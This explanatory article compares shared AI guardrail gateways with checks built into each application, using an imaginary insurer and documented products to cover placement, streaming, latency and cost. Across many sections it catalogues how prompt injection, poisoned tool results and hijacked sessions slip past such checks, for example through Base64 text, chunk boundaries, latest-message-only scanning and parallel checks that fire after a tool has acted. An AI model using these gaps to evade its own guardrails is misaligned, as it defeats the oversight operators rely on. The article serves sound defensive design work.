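# Shared AI guardrail gateways compared with guardrails built into each application

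## What a guardrail checks and where it can be placed

In software built on a large language model (LLM), a guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or alters an input, output or action. Developers add guardrails because training alone does not reliably stop a model from repeating a stranger's bank details or following an instruction hidden in a document. Some guardrails are a few lines of pattern matching, while others are models that classify or judge text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends layering several kinds because a single guardrail is unlikely to provide enough protection.

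A company with dozens of LLM applications can send all its model traffic through a central gateway, a shared proxy between its applications and its model providers, and run its guardrails there. A proxy is a program that receives network traffic on another program's behalf and can read, change or refuse it before passing it on. Alternatively, the company can give each application embedded guardrails, which are checks that run as part of that application, in its code or beside it.

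An imaginary insurer has three LLM applications. Customers use a public claims chatbot, which can look up a policy, open a claim and change the bank account that receives a payout. Claims handlers use an internal tool that condenses the medical notes and police statements in injury reports into a page of text. Engineers use a coding agent, a program that reads the company's source code, edits files and runs commands on their machines with little supervision.

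### One call, hop by hop

A customer tells the chatbot that the kitchen has flooded and asks what the policy pays. The browser sends the application only that sentence and a session token that identifies the customer.

The application then builds a much larger request around the customer's sentence. It starts with the system prompt, the developers' instructions, which the customer never sees. It adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model retains nothing between calls. It searches the insurer's policy documents, pastes in the clauses on water damage, and appends descriptions of the tools the model may request. The request sent to the model provider may not identify the customer, because it usually carries the application's credentials rather than the customer's.

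The reply can be text for the customer or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with, such as a policy lookup and a policy number. For tools like the insurer's, the application's own code runs the call using the tool name and parameters in the model's output, as OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) explains. The lookup therefore goes from the chatbot to the insurer's claims database without passing through the model provider. The application then sends the result to the model in a second request, along with the contents of the first, and the model answers in prose. The application formats and displays that answer, and may store it.

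One question has produced two model requests, two replies, a database query and a message on a screen. A guardrail could be placed at any of these points, and would receive different material at each. A guardrail between the browser and the application receives the customer's words but not the policy clauses. One between the application and the provider receives the clauses and the model's request for a tool, but not the database query itself. One at the database receives the exact policy number, but it receives the conversation only if the application passes it along.

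A guardrail can also check only part of the content that passes through it. Model Armor is Google's service for screening prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation that the service inspects each prompt and each response separately, without the conversation history. Model Armor also does not decode encoded text, such as Base64.

### What the checks look for

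Checks for secrets and personal data are the most mechanical kind, at least where the data has a fixed format. Model Armor's basic mode looks for six types, including credit card numbers, US social security numbers and Google Cloud API keys. Its advanced mode can also mask or replace what it finds, so the rest of the text goes through. At the insurer, the same type of check would guard against the coding agent sending the provider a file that contains a database password, or the chatbot including another customer's phone number in an answer.

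Harmful-content checks classify text by topic and tone. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists the categories as hate, violence, sexual content, insults and misconduct. Injury reports contain a lot of legitimate violent content, which these checks may flag by mistake.

Prompt injection is text written to make a model abandon its instructions. An attacker may enter it directly as a user or plant it in something the application later retrieves, such as a web page or a comment in a code library. AWS lets developers test separately for three attacks that people often group together: prompt injection; jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model break its safety rules; and prompt leakage, which is meant to extract the system prompt.

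Off-topic checks stop requests that are harmless but outside the application's job, such as OpenAI's example of someone asking a business's agent how tall the Empire State Building is. The check needs a description of that job, so in OpenAI's sample assistant for a private equity firm it includes a paragraph on work such as deal screening and investor relations. Different kinds of check can also overlap. OpenAI labelled a request to explain the system prompts as prompt injection, but the off-topic check was the one that fired when it ran the sample.

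A grounding check compares an answer with the sources it is supposed to rest on. If the chatbot promises £10,000 for water damage but the retrieved clause caps the payout at £5,000, the grounding check should catch the error. It needs both texts and must be told which is which. In AWS's *apply_guardrail* documentation, the caller labels each passage, marking one as the source and another as the query. Only the application can be relied on to have those labels, because it retrieved the sources.

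Text classification is poorly suited to deciding whether an action is permitted. If the chatbot has a tool for changing payout accounts, for example, something must determine whether it may change a particular customer's account to a particular number. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools a model can request, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a call with particular values may run. A format check can't replace per-call authorization, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as anyone's. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit). By default, all three gated capabilities but none checked the values of each call, which leaves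 that work to whoever builds the application.

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code with no LLM in it. It denies a call unless:

- the tool is on the operator's list;
- the restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list;
- any sum of money is a real number under a ceiling;
- the call carries a key that prevents it from running twice, where the policy requires one.

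In a test with a mocked payment system and a scripted model output, LangChain's default path switched the payout account to an attacker's, while ScopeGate blocked the identical call. OpenAI suggests the coarser approach of rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and pausing for a further check when the rating is high.

### Deciding and enforcing

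Each of these checks has two parts, which access-control engineers have long called the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the decision point as the part that evaluates the rules and computes a decision, and the enforcement point as the part that carries it out. In a guardrail, the decision point determines whether a request breaks a rule, and the enforcement point then stops, alters or passes the request.

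One program may do both the checking and the blocking, or a separate program may do each. Model Armor only returns a verdict, even in its blocking mode, and Google Cloud makes the calling service responsible for blocking. If a developer at the insurer calls Model Armor and logs the verdict but forgets to write the code that acts on it, the prompt still goes to the model.

### Four placements

**A gateway on the network path.** This placement is modeled on the API gateway. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands through which one program uses another. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), a NIST publication, describes a gateway as a component that hosts many APIs, matches each request to its target, applies policy such as authentication and rate limits, and routes the request onward. *Announcing the AI Gateway Working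 Group* (2026), from the community around Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on many machines, uses "AI gateway" for the same infrastructure with additions for AI traffic, including full-payload inspection to support guardrails.

AI gateways inherit their routing, authentication and rate limits from API gateways. They also follow web application firewalls, which scan web requests for the signatures of known attacks, in letting a central team screen payloads without involving the application's developers. Signatures work less well against prompt injection, because an injection can be an ordinary English sentence.

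In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI gateway, which is middleware between the application and the model provider, from their proposed generative application firewall, a security layer between the user and the application that coordinates the other defences and tracks whole conversations. The distinction is useful because different material passes through each position. But the terms are best read as a vendor's vocabulary, since all seven authors work at NeuralTrust, which sells an AI gateway, and the paper takes its definition of "AI gateway" from NeuralTrust's own product page. The paper also proposes a way to measure the delay that such a firewall adds, but reports no measurements.

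A guardrail can be **a shared service that the application calls**. The application sends text to the service and gets a result, without anything intercepting its traffic. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes one such service, which can assess any text at any point in the application's flow without invoking a model. The insurer's chatbot could use it to check retrieved clauses before they enter a prompt, or a draft answer before the customer reads it. However, developers have to write each call, and the service doesn't check any text they leave out.

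A **sidecar** is a small separate process that the company deploys next to each copy of an application to check its traffic. The traffic need not leave the machine to be checked, and the application's code can stay mostly unchanged, whatever language it is written in. However, the company has to run and update one more process for every copy. That is routine for the claims chatbot, which runs on servers the insurer controls, but the coding agent would need a sidecar on every engineer's laptop.

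**A library inside the application** runs the check in the application's own process. OpenAI's sample replaces the standard client, the code that calls the model, with a wrapped version that runs checks in three stages. It first checks for personal data and harmful content, then checks the input for jailbreaks and off-topic requests, and finally checks the output for personal data. Guardrail frameworks package such checks for reuse. A library can in principle use anything the program holds in memory, including context such as the user's role, which a model call alone may not show. It covers only the calls that developers route through it.

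The same check can run in several places. An application can call Model Armor directly, but the service then only detects problems. The company can instead attach it to an API gateway, an agent gateway or a load balancer, where Google Cloud offers inline blocking without changes to application code. Mellafe Zuvic lists a library, a sidecar and a central gateway as possible placements for ScopeGate's decision function, and argues that all three give the same protection if every call with side effects passes through the enforcement point and the policy stays out of the model's reach. The first condition is important because the placements differ most in which calls pass through them. The evaluation covered only the library.

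### Three meanings of "centralized"

When the insurer's head of security announces that guardrails are now centralized, the engineers could reasonably take this to mean any of three things, each of which can exist without the others. Every application may follow one rule set, a single service may act as the decision point that judges every application's text, or all traffic may have to pass through one enforcement point.

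| Arrangement | Rules | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that applies the same built-in checks to all traffic | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Gateway that calls Model Armor with a different template for each application | Per application | Shared | Shared |
| Applications that call Model Armor directly, all with the same template | Shared | Shared | Per application |
| OpenAI's policy package | Shared | Per application | Per application |
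| AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks | Per application | Per application, from shared scores | Per application |

With the policy package, the rules are central and almost everything else is local. One team keeps the guardrail configuration in a code repository, and other teams install it like any other software package. The jailbreak and off-topic checks in the sample are not entirely local, because they send the text to a small OpenAI model for judgment.

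InvokeGuardrailChecks, which AWS announced in June 2026, is a shared service that leaves each application to decide how to respond. It is the arrangement most likely to be mistaken for central control, because every application calls the same service. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes it as detect-only, meaning that it returns a numeric score for each check, and the application's developers set the threshold and choose the response. Two teams at the insurer could send it the same sentence and get the same score, and one could block the sentence while the other allows it.

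Large systems mix these arrangements freely. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal with centrally published rules, a decision service separate from the enforcing proxy, and a different hub for tools. Chandramouli and Butcher, writing about APIs in general, strongly recommend that security-minded organizations put enforcement next to each application, and suggest controlling the configuration centrally so that auditors can still verify it. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells software for building that kind of system, so this recommendation is also connected to a commercial interest, here one that favors distributed enforcement.

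## How a central gateway screens a request

PayPal's Cosmos gateway, which Sasidharan and colleagues described in October 2026, stands between the company's software and more than 100 models from several providers. In September 2026 it served over 12,000 developers and hundreds of production use cases, and handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words, the units in which providers count text) a day. Its busiest single workload has reached 60,000 requests a minute. Most of what the gateway does to a request does not involve the content, which matters when interpreting its speed figures.

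### One request through PayPal's gateway

Suppose a PayPal engineer's coding agent asks a model to explain a function. The agent writes the request in the format of one provider, such as Anthropic, and attaches an internal access token instead of a provider's key. PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and Envoy passes the request to a separate program, the control service, which makes most of the decisions. The request's body includes the model's name, so Envoy waits for the entire body to arrive before passing it on.

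The control service authenticates the engineer and looks up the requested model by name in a registry of models PayPal supports. It then applies layered access rules to determine whether the engineer may use that model. Forbidden and nonexistent models produce the same "not found" error, so callers can't use the gateway to discover models on restricted release. The spend policy compares the engineer's spending so far with the applicable budgets, and rate limits can stop a burst of calls.

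Data-loss prevention is the first step that reads the prompt's text, and it runs for use cases whose data requires it. Pattern rules and a detection model hosted by PayPal scan for personal and payment data before anything goes to the provider. The model is included because simple patterns don't take into account the surrounding words, which often determine whether a date or number is sensitive. The gateway can block the request, mask the sensitive passages, or replace each value with an invented one of the same format and restore the original when the answer returns. Masking can prevent the provider's model from completing the task, since it can't apply an age rule to a date it can't read. Detection is probabilistic, so Sasidharan and colleagues present this step as a way to reduce exposure, not as a guarantee.

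The control service also obtains the credential the provider accepts, a step called credential brokering. The engineer's agent never receives that credential, so a leaked configuration file doesn't expose the provider key. The paper isn't entirely consistent about the order of the steps. Its overview puts brokering last, after data protection, but its detailed trace puts brokering before the spend check and omits data protection. In both versions, the provider receives nothing until the control service has finished.

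A filter inside Envoy then translates the request into the chosen model's format, and Envoy sends it. The answer comes back as a stream of chunks, because providers send text while the model is still generating it. The filter converts each chunk into the agent's format and extracts the token counts. When the stream ends, the control service calculates the request's cost and adds it to the engineer's total, and Envoy writes a usage record to its access log.

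Voice calls take another path, on which Envoy forwards audio frames as they arrive and never holds a complete body.

### Why the work is split in two

Sasidharan and colleagues divided the steps by what each has to wait for. Authentication, policy and credentials depend on information held elsewhere, such as the staff directory, the spending counters and the secrets store, so those steps run in the control service, outside the Envoy proxy. PayPal can add copies of that service without adding copies of Envoy. Translation needs only the data being translated and a little processor time, so it runs inside Envoy as a small sandboxed module.

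Envoy can consult an outside program through a method called external processing. According to Envoy's *External processing service (proto)*, the program must return exactly one reply for every message it receives, except in two special modes. A single streamed answer can contain thousands of chunks, and PayPal's engineers didn't want a network round trip for each. They do use one of the special modes for a second outside program that collects metrics. In that mode, Envoy sends the program a copy of the traffic and continues without waiting for a reply.

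The split also makes content checks easier to add for requests than for responses. Envoy already holds the complete request text while the control service works, but by default the response body never goes to the control service. PayPal makes an exception when a data-loss-prevention policy has to handle the response, for example to restore values that it replaced in the request.

### What the 4 milliseconds cover

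In a load test, two instances of the gateway, each with four virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, together handled 2,257 requests a second with no failures. They added a median delay of 4 ms per request, and 11 ms at the 99th percentile (the delay that only one request in a hundred exceeds). Halving the load changed none of the percentiles, and doubling the number of instances changed them by 1 ms at most.

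The test conditions favored the gateway. A synthetic provider answered every request after a fixed 110 ms, and all the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from its cache. Sasidharan and colleagues disclose both conditions and make no claim about behavior near saturation.

These figures cover the overhead of authentication, model lookup, credential brokering and request rewriting, but not content moderation. The list of tested steps doesn't include data-loss prevention, and the measurement expressly excludes work on the response body, including the translation of streamed chunks. The paper also describes no check for harmful content or prompt injection, and it lists "further safety and quality controls at the gateway" as work in progress. The benchmark shows that an extra proxy with access rules can add very little overhead, but a figure for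 the overhead of checking the text has to come from another source.

### Gateways that moderate content

Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses a second language model to screen traffic, as Liao describes in the company blog post *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. The gateway first sends a prompt to Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies unsafe text and runs on Cloudflare's own network. If Llama Guard finds a hazard in a category that the customer has set to "block", the gateway doesn't send the prompt to the provider, so it uses none of the provider's tokens. If the category is set to "flag", the gateway logs the finding and sends the prompt on. Llama Guard checks the provider's answer in the same way before the user receives it.

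Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* lists 13 hazard categories for Llama Guard, from violent crimes to elections. A separate, much smaller model checks for prompt injection. The gateway splits long text into segments and checks each one. Llama Guard supports eight languages, so a customer who described a flooded kitchen in Polish would be writing in an unsupported one.

Other gateways call an outside service over the network to check text, then enforce its decision. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* both describe sending text to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and blocking it based on the result. In Microsoft's *llm content safety policy*, the Azure API Management gateway does the same with Azure AI Content Safety.

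Their default settings can leave the model's answers unchecked, which an administrator could easily miss. Kong checks only the input unless someone changes the setting. In Azure API Management, a policy applied to incoming requests doesn't check the model's answers unless the administrator also turns on a separate option. If the insurer set up either one this way, it would screen its customers' questions but not its chatbot's replies.

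With LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, a Bedrock guardrail can check small PNG and JPEG attachments but not PDFs, so the gateway refuses any request with a PDF attached. Many of the insurer's police statements would be PDFs, so claims handlers would have to extract the text first. Alternatively, an administrator could turn on `skip_unscannable_attachments`, but the PDFs would then go to the model without being checked.

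When the gateway blocks a request, it also has to return a response to the application. By default, Kong returns an error with status code 400, which web software also uses for malformed requests, so the application has to read the message to tell the two apart. Kong's "stealth" mode returns a refusal with no detail, while its "verbose" mode names the policy and the reason, which can include the matched text. LiteLLM can instead return the refusal as if it were a successful answer, for chat interfaces that break when they receive an error. The insurer's developers would need to write code to handle whichever form the gateway team chose.

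### How long a guardrail model takes

Cloudflare estimates that Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, typically adds about 500 ms to a request. That is more than a hundred times PayPal's median latency for everything in its benchmark.

Researchers have measured much shorter times for the models themselves. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) timed safety classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama Guard 3, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. *RealGuard* (2026) timed models of three sizes that return only a classification. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) replaces the large model with a small embedding model, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical classifier, such as logistic regression, which uses those numbers to classify the prompt.

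| What ran | Time |
|---|---|
| PayPal's core request path, without content checks | 4 ms median, 11 ms at the 99th percentile |
| *Reflex-Guard*, with logistic regression | 41 ms median, 326 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Direct classifiers in *RealGuard* | 29 ms (1 billion parameters), 50 ms (3 billion), 68 ms (8 billion) |
| Classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090 | 50 to 90 ms |
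| Llama Guard 3 as Cloudflare hosts it | About 500 ms |

The last two rows both cover Llama Guard 3, and neither source explains why their figures differ. The larger figure is probably better for planning around a hosted service, because a hosted check has to cross a network and may queue behind other work, and real prompts may be longer than test prompts.

Slow outliers also matter more for agents than for chatbots. In the *Reflex-Guard* test, the slowest 1% of requests took about eight times the median or longer. If delays were independent, an agent that makes 50 calls would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one delay that long.

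In *RealGuard*, producing a rationale that an auditor can read adds between 218 and 245 ms, several times as long as the verdict alone takes.

A gateway usually cannot use probes, the method that needs the least extra computation in these papers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. It adds only about 4 ms when it shares the computation the main model is already doing, but only whoever runs that model can use it. The insurer's gateway would receive only text from an outside provider, so it could not use probes. PayPal hosts some open-weight models itself, so it could in principle use probes on those.

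LiteLLM can avoid some of the delay by checking the input while the provider processes it and holding back the response until the check finishes. This is reasonable for a question about explosives, where withholding the answer is enough, but it's a poor choice for personal data because the provider receives the prompt even if the check fails. Masking personal data requires checking the input before calling the provider, which is slower.

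Delay also limits how elaborate a check can be. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the guardrail on Uber's customer-facing agents, where one check must finish before the agent starts and another before the user receives the answer. They use lightweight inference because they consider the latency of running a medium or large reasoning model on every request a practical obstacle.

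### Checking an answer while it streams

Streaming lets a user start reading before the model has finished. An output check can interfere with this because it may need text the model hasn't produced yet. If the claims chatbot's answer is 2,000 characters long and the model produces 200 characters a second, the full answer takes ten seconds.

The gateway can hold the whole answer until it passes the check, so no unchecked text reaches the customer and the check can cover the answer as a whole. The customer waits ten seconds, plus the time for the check, and then receives everything at once. LiteLLM does this by default for output checks on streams. Cloudflare does the same at its gateway addresses, returning a single complete reply when a stream is requested.

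Alternatively, the gateway can collect a piece of the answer, check it, release it and start on the next. Model providers' own filters use this method too. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it synchronous mode and describes it as the default on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists the default piece size as 50 characters. At that size, the chatbot's customer waits a quarter of a second plus one check for the first words, and the answer needs 40 checks. With pieces of 1,000 characters, the answer needs only two checks, but the customer waits at least five seconds for the first words. Kong offers the same choice of size through a buffer measured in tokens.

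Slow checks can cancel the benefit of screening an answer in small pieces. If each check takes 500 ms, 40 checks run one after another would take 20 seconds, twice the time needed to generate the answer.

Scanning in small pieces can also miss text that is split between them, such as a bank account number that begins in one piece and ends in the next. Azure API Management can make successive pieces overlap, but doesn't by default. LiteLLM rescans all the text so far at regular intervals, which catches the number but repeats a lot of work. By default it scans every five chunks, so an answer of 500 chunks takes 100 scans, which process 25,250 chunks in total.

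Cisco instead uses a simpler scanning method. Its gateway holds the first 1,024 bytes, then scans with only pattern matching each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. Pattern matching is fast enough to keep up with the text, but it is much better at finding an account number than at recognizing a threat phrased in ordinary words.

*ADTGuard* (2026) describes a method that checks each token as the model generates it. The check adds about 2.3 ms per token, which would add about 2.4 seconds to a 1,024-token answer. Like a probe, the method reads the model's internal state, so it belongs with the model rather than at a gateway in front of someone else's model.

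The remaining option is to deliver the text immediately and check it afterward. The user notices no delay but may read text that the filter later rejects. In AWS's asynchronous mode, the filter blocks only the chunks that come after it detects a violation, and it can't mask personal data. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the equivalent mode in Azure OpenAI is guaranteed to flag a violation within about 1,000 characters. That is half of the chatbot's answer, or five seconds of text.

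Microsoft recommends that applications using the asynchronous mode remove or cover text they have already displayed if the filter later flags it. The protection therefore depends on code in the application, even when the filter is central. Microsoft suggests the buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools. Under that guidance, the insurer's claims chatbot would use the buffered mode and its coding agent would use the asynchronous mode.

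The advice is riskier for the coding agent because a program may act on text that a person would only read. Hiding a command on the screen doesn't undo it once it has run. Cisco's gateway addresses this by holding all the pieces of a streamed tool call until the stream ends, while letting ordinary text through.

Turning on an output guardrail may not let an administrator stop a streamed answer, because some products only record what they find or don't check streams at all. LiteLLM can be set to scan the assembled answer once at the end, which its documentation calls "detect-and-log, not prevention". On Cloudflare's REST API, the customer receives the full stream whatever the filter finds. MLflow, another gateway, doesn't run output guardrails on streaming requests.

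### The cost of rereading a conversation

Because an agent sends its whole history with every call, a filter that reads each request in full rereads that history each time.

Take an agent that makes 50 calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The filter reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and 50,000 on the last:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,000 × (50 × 51 ÷ 2) = 1,275,000 tokens

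If the filter read only the new text, it would read 50,000 tokens. Rereading the earlier text on every call multiplies that by 25.5. The multiplier grows with the number of calls and equals (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 for *n* calls. An agent that makes 100 calls would send 5,050,000 tokens through the filter instead of 100,000.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails bills text in units of 1,000 characters, multiplied by the number of safeguards in use, according to AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*. With three safeguards, and at roughly four characters per token, the agent's 50 calls would use about 15,300 units with full rereading and 600 without it. The checks would also add 25 seconds to the 50 calls at Cloudflare's 500 ms per request, and longer requests may take longer.

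Checking responses as they stream also multiplies the bill. AWS gives the example of a team whose guardrail worked well in a pilot with two developers but hit its usage limits when all 15 started work. When a coding assistant writes a 5,000-character function, the default interval of 50 characters triggers 100 checks. Each check costs a full unit per safeguard, however short the text, so three safeguards use 300 units. Checking every 1,000 characters would reduce this to five checks and 15 units.

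Several products let an administrator restrict the filter, but the settings do different things:

- LiteLLM's `only_scan_new_messages` stores a fingerprint of each piece of text that has passed, and skips that text on later calls in the same session.
- LiteLLM's `experimental_use_latest_role_message_only` sends only the most recent user message on input checks.
- Kong's `text_source` can limit the check to what users wrote, which drops the system prompt and the model's replies but keeps earlier user messages. For Kong's custom guardrail plugin, documentation from Pulumi, a maker of tools for configuring cloud systems, also shows the value `last_message`.
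- AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* offers a choice between selective and comprehensive checking, separately for user messages and system prompts. Under AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the caller can select which content in a message the guardrail assesses.

New text in a conversation doesn't always come from the user. When the insurer's coding agent opens a file, the file's contents enter the conversation, and an attacker may have planted instructions there. A filter that reads only the latest user message can miss them. AWS's sample code for checking input has the same weakness, because it screens the user's short message and passes the rest of the conversation to the model unchecked. LiteLLM's fingerprints are safer here, since any text that hasn't passed before counts as new.

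A filter that reads only new text can miss an attack spread over several messages that each look harmless on their own. LiteLLM advises full scans for rules that have to weigh new text together with earlier text. It stores fingerprints of text it has already checked by guardrail name and session, and keeps them for 24 hours by default. As documented, if an administrator tightens a rule during a session, text that passed under the old rule could go unchecked for the rest of that session.

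The saving also depends on the application, because LiteLLM can recognize old text only if the application sends the same session identifier with every call. Without one, LiteLLM scans everything again. To reduce scanning further in coding tools, AWS recommends checking the user's input when it arrives and the finished code before the tool saves or commits it, instead of scanning every intermediate token. A gateway that handles only model traffic cannot detect when a tool is about to write a file, so the check on finished code has to run in the tool itself.

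## How guardrails built into an application work

An application's developers can put a check between any two steps of their own code. In the insurer's claims chatbot, a question about a flooded kitchen passes five points where a check would make sense.

Before the chatbot builds the prompt, it has only the customer's sentence and the session that identifies the customer. A check at this point processes a dozen words instead of several pages, and can reject an off-topic request before the chatbot runs a search or calls a model.

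The chatbot then retrieves documents. Each one is still separate text with a known origin, so the chatbot can apply stricter checks to a customer's uploaded letter than to the insurer's own policy wording. It can also drop one suspicious document and still answer the question.

The third point is the model's raw output, which may be prose, a tool call or both. If the model requests a tool, a fourth check can run just before the tool executes, when the application has the exact values for the call.

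The fifth point comes just before the chatbot displays or stores the finished answer. Developers can easily overlook storage, but the chatbot resends earlier turns with every call, so if it saves a rejected draft it did not display, the model receives that text on the next turn.

NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails library has checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, for most of these points. *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds. Input rails receive the user's message, retrieval rails receive the retrieved passages, execution rails receive the inputs and results of tools and other custom actions, and output rails receive the model's response. Dialog rails instead steer a conversation over several turns. According to *Guardrails Process*, they work on a "canonical form" of each message, a short standard label for what the user means. "Kitchen's under water, what do I get?" and "Am I covered for floods?"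 could both become "ask about coverage", and a script written in NVIDIA's Colang language would determine what the chatbot does next.

A developer can also run the input and output rails on a message without asking the main model for an answer. According to NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails*, this check returns a status (passed, modified or blocked), the final text, and the name of any rail that blocked the message. In normal use, a blocked request gets a refusal message instead of an answer. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* notes that the library has no general switch for recording verdicts without acting on them, so a team that wants this shadow mode has to write a non-blocking flow itself.

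The order of the rails also matters. A rail that masks personal data has to finish before another rail sends the text to an outside moderation service. If a developer runs the two in parallel to save time, the service receives the unmasked text.

### Repairing an answer instead of refusing it

The Guardrails AI library consists of small checks called validators. Each validator receives a value, usually model output, and returns a pass or a fail. A fail includes an error message and sometimes a replacement value. The developer chooses what happens when each validator fails.

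In the library's documentation, an example model outputs "damn you!". With the "fix" action, the application receives the replacement value, "you!". With "reask", the library sends the model the error message, including the list of forbidden words, and requests another answer, up to a limit the developer sets. The "noop" action logs the failure and continues, which amounts to running a single validator in shadow mode.

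Fixing the output is fast, but it only works well when deleting or replacing a few characters leaves usable text. It suits personal data, where the validator can return an anonymized version of the same text. A customer reply cut down to "You!" is little better than the original. Asking the model again produces a proper sentence, but the customer has to wait for another model call.

For more complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends that validators raise exceptions, which are errors that the surrounding code catches and handles. The insurer's chatbot could then pass a conversation to a human claims handler when the grounding check fails and ask the model to rephrase when the language is rude, and only the application can do both.

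### Checks around tools

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, attaches guardrails to agents and to tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail receives the same input as the agent and returns a true-or-false value called a tripwire, along with any extra information the developer wants to keep. If the tripwire is true, the SDK throws an error and halts the run. Output guardrails check the agent's final answer in the same way.

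The SDK runs input guardrails only if their agent is the first in the chain, and output guardrails only if it is the last. If the insurer divided its chatbot into a reception agent, a policy agent and a reply agent, input or output guardrails attached to the policy agent would never run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

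Tool guardrails run before and after every call to the tool they belong to, and can allow the call, reject it with a message or halt the run. The agent can continue after a rejection. In OpenAI's example, a guardrail rejects a call containing a secret key, with a message to remove secrets first, so the model can correct the call and try again.

However, the pipeline applies only to function tools, which developers define themselves. It doesn't cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or patching files. The insurer's coding agent would mostly use tools like those. OpenAI suggests human approval for shell commands. The run pauses before the action, and the application can save the run's state and resume it once someone approves or rejects the request.

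Embedded guardrails are also code, so they can have bugs. One of OpenAI's samples is supposed to stop customers from getting a support agent to do their math homework. In OpenAI's guide, the tripwire fires when the message is *not* homework, so the guardrail would let homework through and block all other messages. OpenAI's other page has the correct condition. A test with one homework question and one normal question would have caught the mistake.

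Tool results also need checking. With NeMo's default engine, they bypass the input rails. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* gives an example in which a client-lookup tool returns the words "BOMB ME" as a customer's ID. With only input rails on, the phrase typically appears in the model's answer, and adding output rails typically replaces that answer with a refusal. Output rails wouldn't help if a poisoned result led the model to call another tool instead of writing text.

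NVIDIA's newer engine, IORails, which is still experimental, checks both tool calls and their results. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, a call must name a tool that the application declared, with arguments that fit the tool's declared format, and a result must match a call that the model made earlier in the conversation. Both tests check only structure, so a police statement containing a hidden instruction would pass if it came back under the right call number.

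A team also has to choose between the engines. IORails does not run dialog scripts, retrieval rails or custom actions, so the insurer couldn't get tool validation and retrieval rails from the same engine. If someone misspells a tool rail's name in the settings file, the library by default switches to the older engine, runs none of the new tool checks and logs only a warning. Developers can set an option that raises an error instead.

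Authorizing each call remains a separate job, which NVIDIA recommends leaving to the application or to the service that owns the data.

### Running the check and the model at the same time

The Agents SDK starts input guardrails at the same time as the agent by default, to avoid the delay that a slow check adds. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail trips.

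Suppose an attacker has taken over a customer's session and tells the chatbot to send the payout to a new account. With made-up but plausible timings, the run could go like this:

| Time | Agent | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Sends the request to the model | Starts checking the message |
| 300 ms | Receives a call to the account-change tool | Still checking |
| 350 ms | Changes the account | Still checking |
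| 500 ms | Stops with an error | Trips |

The guardrail reached the right verdict, and the log records a blocked request. The payout will still go to the attacker.

Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the verdict and removes this risk. Alternatively, the insurer could keep the parallel check for questions and lookups, and write the account-change tool to wait for the verdict before acting. Most customers would then notice no delay, and the few who change their bank details would wait half a second.

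NeMo's IORails engine also has a parallel mode. Like LiteLLM's, it holds back the model's response until the verdict arrives. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* explains that the engine cancels the model call if the rails find a problem before the model finishes. IORails doesn't execute tools itself, and the application can't act on a tool call it hasn't received, so no tool call in the response runs before the verdict.

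This mode can waste tokens, but it doesn't risk acting on an unsafe request. In NVIDIA's illustration, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the application pays for some text that nobody reads on those requests and saves time on the other 98%. The mode works only when the answer isn't streamed. With streaming, IORails runs the rails before generating the answer.

### A rule that reads the claim's status

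The insurer doesn't want its chatbot to promise a payout before a claims handler has approved the claim. The chatbot could enforce this with a check on each draft answer:

```
function check_draft(draft, session):
    promise = find_payout_promise(draft)
    if promise is none:
        return draft

    claim = claims_db.find_claim(
        customer = session.customer_id,
        subject  = promise.subject)

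    if claim exists and claim.status == "approved":
        return draft

    log("unapproved payout promise", session.id)
    return "A claims handler has to approve your claim
            before we can confirm a payment."
```

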